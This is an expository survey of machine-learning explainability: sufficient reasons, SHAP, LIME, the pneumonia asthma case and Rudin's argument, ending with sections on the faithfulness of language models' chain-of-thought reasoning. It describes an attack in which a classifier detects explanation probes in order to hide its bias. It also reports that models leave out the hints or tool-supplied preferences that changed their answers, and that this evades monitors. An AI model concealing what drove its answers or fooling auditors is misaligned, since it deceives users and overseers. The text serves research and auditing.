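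Each kind of explanation determines the other. A sufficient reason must contain at least one member of every contrastive explanation, because otherwise all the values in that explanation could change and alter the label. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, much as Reiter's diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Here, {debt, guarantor} is the only minimal set that hits both {debt} and {guarantor}, and those two are the only minimal sets that hit {debt, guarantor}.

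A contrastive explanation guarantees a different label only if everything else about the applicant stays the same. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it by identifying which other values must stay the same. In the loan example, lower debt leads to approval as long as her income stays high, whether or not she finds a guarantor. Finding a guarantor leads to approval regardless of her income and debt. The condition on income is useful to know for someone who might pay off her debt by taking a less demanding job at a lower salary.

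### When a readable path misleads

Engineers often recommend decision trees because people can read them. Consider a tree for the loan rules that tests income, debt and guarantor in that order, and an applicant with high income, high debt and a guarantor. Her path is:

1. Income high? Yes.
2. Debt low? No.
3. Guarantor? Yes. Approve.

Having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval, since the lender approves everyone who has one. Someone who took the whole path as the reason might think the applicant's high income helped, or even that she needed the high debt.

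A tree that tests for a guarantor first would give her a path with only one condition, but it would have the same problem with other applicants. If an applicant has no guarantor, the tree has to test both income and debt. If it tests income first, an applicant with high income and high debt gets a path that includes income, which made no difference. If it tests debt first, debt is the redundant condition for an applicant with low debt and low income. So every tree for these two rules gives some applicant a path with a redundant condition.

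The redundancy can be much greater. *No silver bullet* (2023) cites a proof that some trees have a path that tests all m inputs when one suffices. It also reports measurements on trees and on decision lists, which are rules tried in order until one applies. On the worst-affected datasets, an average of about 60% of the conditions in explanations were unnecessary for trees built by the program Interpretable AI, and about 50% for lists built by the program CN2. Some explanations were at least 80% redundant, although many datasets also had explanations with no redundancy. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were unnecessary.

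With a decision list, a reader can also make the opposite mistake of citing too little. The loan rules could take this form:

1. If there is a guarantor, approve.
2. If debt is high, refuse.
3. If income is low, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 2 refuses our original applicant for high debt, but high debt alone is not sufficient for refusal, because rule 1 approves people with high debt if they have a guarantor. A correct reason must include something that kept rule 1 from applying.

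Even in a finite automaton, one of the simplest machines in computer science, the sequence of states accurately describes a run but may not identify the shortest reason for the result. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives an example in which an automaton reads a word letter by letter and reaches an accepting state after two b's. For words of the same length, a b in the third position alone guarantees acceptance, but the sequence of states doesn't show this.

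*No silver bullet* concludes that people cannot reliably find reasons that are both correct and minimal by inspecting such models, which is a demanding standard. State and colleagues treat the path through a tree as an explanation, and consider trees intelligible unless they are large. The disagreement is partly about which question an explanation should answer. The path faithfully records the steps, and its conditions are sufficient for the label, even if some are unnecessary. A sufficient reason depends only on which inputs get which labels, so two programs that work differently inside have the same sufficient reasons if their labels always agree. An engineer looking for a bug needs the path, but the shorter reason is usually more useful to an applicant. *No silver bullet* includes no experiment on whether people misread paths, and its figures measure only redundancy.

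### How hard the reasons are to find

The deletion algorithm runs one check per input, so its running time depends mainly on how hard each check is. The check is easy for a decision tree, because a program can go through the leaves with a different label and test whether the fixed values rule out the path to each one. The program can therefore find one sufficient reason in polynomial time, and it can also find all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, point out that the same check is fast for some restricted kinds of logic circuit.

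Decision lists are much harder to explain than decision trees, though they look just as simple. An input reaches a rule only if every earlier rule fails, and a long series of such conditions can encode any SAT problem. *No silver bullet* proves that it is NP-complete even to decide whether some change of inputs could alter a list's prediction. A method that is fast on every list is therefore unlikely to exist. The same holds for neural networks, because a network can compute any decision list. In the experiments, however, solvers handled each list in a fraction of a second.

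A minimal reason also may not be the shortest. The deletion algorithm may stop at a set of five inputs, none of which can be removed, even though a different set of two would also suffice. Arenas and colleagues do not expect polynomial-time algorithms for such optimisation tasks in general, but they prove that, for decision trees and the restricted circuits, a program can find a shortest reason with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver.

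For some classifiers, no short sufficient reason exists. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel give the example of a classifier that checks whether an even number of its n yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Changing any single input changes the label, so each input is a contrastive explanation by itself. A sufficient reason must include at least one input from every contrastive explanation, so the only sufficient reason is the set of all n inputs.

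In a decision tree, a reason never needs more inputs than the longest path has tests. In linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks, the length of a reason may grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every decision of a classifier with yes-or-no inputs has a sufficient reason of at most k inputs, then 2k<sup>k</sup> different reasons are enough to explain all its decisions. For k = 3 that is 54, however many inputs the classifier has. An auditor could read 54 reasons in an afternoon, but not all the reasons needed for a typical network.

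### Scores instead of sets

Many explanation programs give each input a score instead of selecting a set of inputs. The best known is SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs. Imagine that someone learns the applicant's values one at a time, in random order, and updates the expected output after each. An input's Shapley value is the average change when its turn comes. For n inputs, the formula for input i is

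φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of inputs without i. SHAP takes v(S) to be the expected output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values.

For the approved applicant with high income, high debt and a guarantor, count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and treat all eight possible applicants as equally likely:

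| What is known | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/8 |
| High income | 3/4 |
| High debt | 1/2 |
| High income and high debt | 1/2 |
| A guarantor, with or without the rest | 1 |

Income changes the expected output only if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. The change is then 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8, so income's Shapley value is 1/24. Debt gets −1/12 and the guarantor gets 5/12. Income and debt both get nonzero values, although logicians call them irrelevant because neither appears in any sufficient reason or contrastive explanation for this applicant.

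This does little harm here, because the guarantor has by far the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the scores are seriously misleading. A model has two inputs and produces a number:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the case to explain. The first input is a sufficient reason by itself, because the output is 1 whenever that input is 1, whatever the second input is.

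The expected output is 3/4 when neither input is known, 1 when the first is known, and 5/4 when only the second is known. Revealing the first input raises the expectation from 3/4 to 1 if it is revealed first, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if it is revealed second. These changes average to 0, which is the first input's score. Revealing the second input raises the expectation by 1/2 if it is revealed first and changes nothing otherwise, so its score is 1/4. The second input therefore gets all the weight, although only the first one matters.

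A defender of Shapley-based scores could answer that they are meant to divide the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs, not to identify sufficient reasons. They do this correctly, since 0 + 1/4 = 1 − 3/4. Once we choose the function v, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. The second input does affect the model's output in other cases, so the scores are useful to an analyst who wants to know how much each input moves predictions on average. They can also give a rough ranking of the inputs when the shortest sufficient reason is too long to read.

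This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why she got this result. If the second input were her savings and the first her debt, she might take the scores as a reason to change her savings, which could not alter the output. Létoffé and colleagues blame SHAP's choice of v rather than Shapley values themselves, and propose replacing it with one based on the logical definition of a sufficient reason. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use a simpler score, the share of sufficient reasons that contain the input, so irrelevant inputs always score zero.

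### Large models and long reasons

Proofs are currently practical for much smaller models than many organisations use. The neural networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment had between 273 and 1,121 parameters, while ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier by current standards, has more than 11 million. Proofs are more practical for tree ensembles. In Ignatiev and colleagues' work with XGBoost models of 50 trees per class, finding one sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average.

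The reasons were often long. The experiment covered 3,755 predictions on 21 public datasets, which had 27 inputs on average:

| Model | Average length of a sufficient reason | Average number of inputs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Small neural networks | 19.7 | 2.1 |

Few applicants would find a list of 20 facts helpful as an answer to "why was I refused?", even if the answer is correct. The contrastive explanations were far shorter, with a median length of one input for both kinds of model.

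For images, a formal reason is normally a set of pixels, which may mean nothing to a person. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, instead look for minimal sets of concepts, such as "harbour" for a picture that a network labels as a ship. They erase concepts from the network's internal representation of the picture and see whether the label changes. Checking every combination would take exponentially long, so they assume that restoring a concept never moves the label away from the original one. Under that assumption, one run of the network's final part is enough.

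This works on ResNet-18 and other realistic networks but gives a weaker guarantee. Canizales and colleagues support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that erasing one concept may also change others. Such a reason covers only versions of one picture with different concepts erased, so it doesn't establish that every picture with a harbour gets the label "ship".

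### Impossible applicants and rival reasons

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of input values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose nobody will act as guarantor for a person with high debt. Every real applicant with high debt is then refused, but the solver still finds a counterexample, a person with high debt and a guarantor. It therefore adds "no guarantor" to the reason unnecessarily. It also returns {guarantor} as a contrastive explanation, which implies that the applicant could reverse the refusal by finding a guarantor, although this is impossible.

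Engineers can exclude such cases by adding constraints about the world. A program by State and colleagues lets users write these as linear constraints. But each constraint is another premise, and a false one can exclude real people. If a constraint says that people with high debt never find guarantors, but a few do, "high debt" would be an incorrect reason.

A decision may also have several sufficient reasons. For an applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor, {low income, no guarantor} and {high debt, no guarantor} could each guarantee refusal, and they are equally short. The deletion algorithm finds the one about debt if it frees income first, and the one about income if it frees debt first. A programmer may have chosen that order arbitrarily, much as MYCIN's rule numbers determined the order of its questions. A lender could also choose it deliberately, for example to avoid mentioning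 an input that might cause complaints.

No logical criterion determines which of the two the applicant should receive. Showing her both would be best here, but larger models can have too many to show. When Ignatiev and colleagues searched their tree ensembles for all the closest inputs with a different label, the number ranged from 1 to 17,697, and 428 of the 3,755 searches did not finish within five minutes. Cuartas Granada and colleagues propose a score that removes the need to choose. It would give "no guarantor" 1 and the other two facts 1/2 each, but the applicant could not tell from these numbers which facts go together.

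Finally, whoever runs the solver needs the model itself. An applicant or outside auditor who can only submit cases and see the labels can't encode the model for the solver. Létoffé and colleagues describe a version of these explanations that uses a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, but it can only rule out counterexamples in that sample. One can also train a readable tree to imitate the black box and explain the tree instead. State and colleagues stress that this depends on how closely the two agree. Where they differ, a result proved about the tree may be false of the classifier that made the decision.

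### Sufficient for the label, whether or not the label is right

A sufficient reason can expose a bad classifier. If the lender's model relies on the postcode, a solver can prove that the postcode alone guarantees refusal. An auditor with the proof can see this even if a program generates a plausible explanation about debt. But the proof doesn't show whether people in that district repay their loans, because the solver only has information about which labels the classifier gives.

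Similarly, {high debt, no guarantor} guarantees a refusal even if the debt on file is someone else's. The applicant has to find that error herself, but the sufficient reason leaves her only two entries to check, because a mistake about her income alone could not have changed the result.

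## Tests on models: why accurate black boxes are hard to trust

A classifier can predict past cases accurately and still give dangerous advice. In the best-known example, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained models in the 1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped that doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable, and admit the others to hospital.

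### The asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a neural network with about 600 weights, and they considered it a weakness that the network was a black box, because it is hard to inspect what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

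Another method, which produced if-then rules, learned from one of the project's datasets that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who followed the rule and sent such patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered the risk.

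The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from its inputs, but they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also wrongly given asthma a negative weight, but the team could see that weight and change it.

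The story depends partly on the memory of Rich Caruana, who worked on the original project. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* but don't print the asthma rule. They warn that their records covered only hospital patients, so relying on any model trained on them means assuming that people who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. This warning is correct, but only the asthma rule shows a doctor which patients to worry about.

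### A readable model of the same patients

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a type of model called a GA2M. It gives each input its own curve, which turns the input's value into a risk score, and adds the scores up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Here p is the probability of death, f<sub>j</sub> is the curve for input j, and the last sum covers a few pairs of inputs that matter in combination. An extra point of risk multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% probability of death to 23%.

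The pneumonia model has one graph for each of its 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look through all 56. The asthma graph showed a lower risk, which confirms that the pattern was in the data. An expert can set that graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s team had overlooked both, although some of their models were readable too, so experts can miss a bad pattern even when the model lets them see it.

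Even a correct reading of the graphs doesn't establish causes. The curves can change when engineers add or remove an input, because the model divides an effect among correlated inputs. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether a jump in risk at age 67 was due to retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

The usual accuracy measure for such models is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs:

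| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs (GA2M) | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M matched or beat both black boxes. The table has no row for the 1990s neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M. The GA2M is less readable on the second task, where it has over 4,000 terms and a doctor can examine only those that matter most for a particular patient.

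Caruana and colleagues also quote a much wider gap, 0.86 for a neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in a smaller study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), which used 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing. A rule learner in that study scored 0.851, not significantly below the network's 0.863. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training cases, so its 0.774 is probably due more to how the researchers selected its variables than to its being a readable model.

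### Why the test score missed the problem

None of these scores could have revealed the mistake about asthma. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatic ones had benefited from the same intensive care. Correcting the model would probably have lowered its test score.

The score measures how well a model predicts what happened to patients under the treatment they received. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know what will happen under a different treatment. This gap affects Cooper, Abraham and colleagues' estimate of how useful their network could be. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of those had a dire outcome, meaning death, a severe complication or intensive care. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper, Abraham and colleagues state that their estimate assumes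 these patients would have done just as well at home.

A single accuracy figure can mislead in a simpler way. When Ambrosino and colleagues trained their rule learner to treat all errors as equally bad, 89.9% of its predictions were right, but it labelled as low risk 422 of the 451 patients who died. When they trained it to treat missing a death as 30 times as bad as labelling a survivor high risk, accuracy fell to 44.6%. It then labelled 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died. Only this less accurate version met the doctors' target of about 1% deaths in the low-risk group.

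In a 2017 talk, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still be unsafe until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case clearly supports a weaker conclusion, that testing a model on past records is not enough to show that it is safe. It leaves open whether anything other than expert review and editing could make the model safe.

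### How LIME explains a prediction

Engineers often want a black box's accuracy and an explanation as well. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), an essay on this debate, points out that an after-the-fact explanation generally doesn't use the function that made the prediction. It uses a simpler function that imitates it. LIME is a widely used method of this kind, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works with any classifier that it can run on new inputs:

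1. Describe the input in parts that a person understands, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Choose a few parts and fit a weighted sum of them to the outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the chosen parts, LIME looks for the linear function g that minimises

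Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

where f is the black box, z is a variant, z′ lists the parts it keeps, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is its weight at distance D from the original. The engineer chooses σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

This choice can change the explanation a great deal. Take the classifier that follows the two loan rules, and the applicant it refused, who has high income, high debt and no guarantor. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and let "removing" a fact mean replacing it with its opposite. Fitting a sum to two different neighbourhoods gives these weights:

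| Applicants used for the fit | High income | High debt | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, weighted equally | +1/4 | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| Only her and the three who differ from her in one fact | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The narrow neighbourhood gives her the more useful answer, that either lower debt or a guarantor would have been enough. The wide one makes the guarantor look three times as important as the debt. It also fits badly, since it predicts 1/4 for the applicant herself, whom the classifier refused. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful where the black box is strongly nonlinear, and suggest showing users how well the explanation fits.

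LIME can expose faults, as the asthma rule did. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", so it would have failed on text from other sources. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

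The random variants add some uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### A racist classifier with innocent explanations

An explanation that reveals a fault is useful evidence against a model, but a company may want a biased model to pass inspection. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested an attack that such a company could use. The attack exploits the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create, many of which look unlike any real person. A program that recognises these inputs can give unbiased answers whenever an explanation method is probing it.

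They built such a program in four steps:

1. Write a biased classifier that uses only race, or only gender.
2. Write a harmless classifier that uses a feature unrelated to race or gender.
3. Train a random forest of 100 trees to tell real records from artificial variants.
4. Send real records to the biased classifier and variants to the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, keeping 10% of each dataset for testing. Decisions on these real records were based on race or gender alone, but the researchers report that neither method flagged the sensitive attribute as important for any test case.

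The attack requires deliberate fraud, so it does not show that explanations are usually wrong for models whose owners are not trying to deceive anyone. It does show that a harmless-looking explanation cannot rule out fraud when a model's owner has a reason to cheat. An auditor could detect this particular fraud without explanations by comparing outcomes across groups of real defendants.

Researchers have since worked on defences against this attack, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. But an attacker who knows how a new method creates its variants can train a new detector on them. SHAP can also mislead without an attacker, as in the example from Létoffé and colleagues. Their corrected scores would not by themselves stop a model from detecting artificial inputs.

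### Randomised networks and conflicting explanations

Many methods for explaining image classifiers produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels supposedly responsible for the label. To test these maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change.

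Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel affects the output, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any information from the network. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may find the map convincing, but it would look similar for a network that could no longer recognise birds. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a method that highlighted random pixels would also pass.

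Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that explanation methods also often disagree with each other. Their paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on tables, text and images, checking, for instance, how many of the top features two methods shared and whether they ranked them in the same order. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way of deciding which method to believe.

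This can happen without a calculation error, as the case of the refused loan applicant shows. SHAP would give her high income +1/12, her high debt −7/24 and the missing guarantor −5/12. These values match neither row of the LIME table. Each result is correct, but they measure slightly different things about the same classifier, so a lender could again pick whichever suited it best.

### Rudin's argument

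Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that an explanation that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches it in only 90% of cases is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs.

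This is a strong objection to imitations like LIME's, but it doesn't apply to sufficient reasons. If a proof shows that high debt and no guarantor guarantee refusal, that claim is exactly true of the black box, even though it doesn't reproduce the rest of the model. So far, such proofs are practical only for fairly small models.

Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate on tables with meaningful columns. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and she expects at least one of them will often be simple. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. Engineers who can read a model are also more likely to find errors in the data, as Caruana and colleagues did when their model's graph for heart rate had a strange shape.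 The database had stored both normal and missing heart rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

Belle mentions a notional plot from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. Critics have called the plot ill-defined. Measurements on tabular data fit Rudin's view better than they fit the plot. The error rates of the eight pneumonia models in the 1997 study were all within one percentage point of each other. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven types of additive model, relatives of the GA2M, with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

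*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It reports that the network clearly beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A lender who wants the highest possible accuracy may therefore still have a reason to use a black box, although an average lead across many datasets doesn't show that it would help with that lender's applicants.

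Rudin's case is weakest for images, signals and text. Unlike a column called "debt", a single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a separate curve for each pixel would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and her co-workers have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which a person can look at. But the network still computes how similar two parts are, and nobody can tell from its weights how it does so. Construe's team also needed learned models to produce competitive labels from readable descriptions of electrocardiograms.

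### Trust without an explanation

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so being able to verify that a method works can matter more than being able to explain it. He is responding to the view that a computer's advice must be justified, in Swartout's sense, as well as accurate. The tetracycline rule in MYCIN was sound even though the program didn't contain the reason for it. A wrong explanation can also do harm if it persuades doctors to abandon a treatment that works.

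The comparison with drugs is good, but it sets a higher standard than most classifiers meet. Drug trials compare outcomes for patients who get the drug and patients who don't. The pneumonia models had only passed a test on old records, in which nobody had acted on their predictions. A comparable trial would let doctors use the model's advice for one group of patients and then compare deaths in both groups. Such trials are feasible. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues cite one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

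A trial could have caught the asthma mistake, but some patients might have died before it did. It could also have missed a similar mistake about a smaller group. Suppose that 20 of the patients treated on the model's advice have a rare condition, and that sending them home raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. About two more of them would die, too few to distinguish from chance, and the overall result might still favour the model. An expert who could read the model might notice the mistake in the condition's graph before the trial began.

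A successful trial also covers only the circumstances in which it took place. If a hospital later changes how it treats some patients, the classifier's predictions may no longer be accurate for them. Drugs have this problem too, but a drug's chemistry stays the same across hospitals, whereas a classifier may depend on local habits that nobody wrote down, such as sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

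## Tests on models: does a language model's written reasoning justify its answer?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Many now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the lender's two rules and the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, a model might write: "Her income is high, but so is her debt, so rule 1 fails. Could rule 2 help? The file lists no guarantor. Refuse." The rule system's record contains nearly the same steps. On a harder problem, the model may try an answer, find a fault in it and go back, much as Construe abandons an interpretation.

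The rule system cannot refuse anyone without running the checks in its record. A language model predicts its answer, like the rest of its text, from the question and what it has already written. It can write that both rules fail and then approve the loan. It could also refuse because of the applicant's postcode, which is also in the question, and still write those sensible sentences about debt. A reader can spot the contradiction in the first case, but can't tell from the text that the postcode decided the second.

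People often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

### Planting a hint

To check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out influences on its answer, researchers add a known influence to the prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. A typical hint, reproduced in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), the prompt includes metadata that labels 0.24609375 as the peer-reviewed answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention the hint.

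Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that suggested answers and similar biases changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which get extra training to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it. When Anthropic's training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

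Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Somebody then had to decide whether each text acknowledged the hint, and this turned out to matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same cases in several ways. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the remaining cases to three language models for a vote. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer:

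| What the hint was | Cases | Acknowledged, by phrase search and vote | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggestion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An appeal to consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing an answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| A way to exploit the grading | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
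| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest for suggestions. In 883 of those cases the first method found an acknowledgment and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. A model may mention that the professor favours A but then give only the chemistry as its reason for choosing A. Claude's stricter standard is closer to what an applicant needs, because a passing reference to a manager's note would not tell her that the note decided her case.

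DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the first method and 74.8% by the second. Anthropic measured 39%, but it used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. I would not put much weight on any single percentage in this literature, or on rankings based on one. The finding that models sometimes leave out what changed their answer is much more secure, because it holds under every method.

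A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who sees only the answer, as an applicant probably would, therefore gets a much less complete account than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not make the reasoning unfaithful, since no step-by-step narrative can report everything a network computes. This is a fair objection to general verdicts on chains of thought, because a text can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly. But in these tests the omitted hint changed the answer, so the written justification lacks its most important premise.

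The tests also cover only cases in which a hint changes the model's answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer 67% to 76% of the time, and many did not mention the misleading hint in those cases either. Newer models may use hints less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them so rarely that the company's existing tests had become less informative.

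### Influences that arrive through a file

In practice, a lender's AI assistant would look up the applicant's file, old e-mails and a colleague's notes, and any of these could sway its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested such influences in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. It came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, a program the model calls to fetch information.

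They counted a text as faithful only if it recorded the decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The share of all cases with a hidden influence is then

hidden = followed × (1 − recorded),

where "followed" is the share of answers that match the preference and "recorded" is the share of those whose text admits the tailoring. If half the answers followed the preference and 60% of those admitted it, 20% of all cases would involve a hidden influence.

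In all 15 models, hidden influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The models also admitted tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because hidden influence from the user's message rose.

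Gema and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how likely each answer was to have been tailored. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Access to the chain of thought raised the AUC by at most 0.02, with no clear gain for evidence from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited slightly in every condition. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would therefore get the least help in detecting influences from the applicant's file, which is where a lender's assistant gets most of its information.

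### Cutting and altering the text

Researchers can also change the reasoning, rather than add to the question, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, each time asking the model to answer from what was left.

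The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% with or without it. The model seems to have determined those answers before generating the reasoning, so the reasoning explained them after the fact, even though it appeared before the answer in the text.

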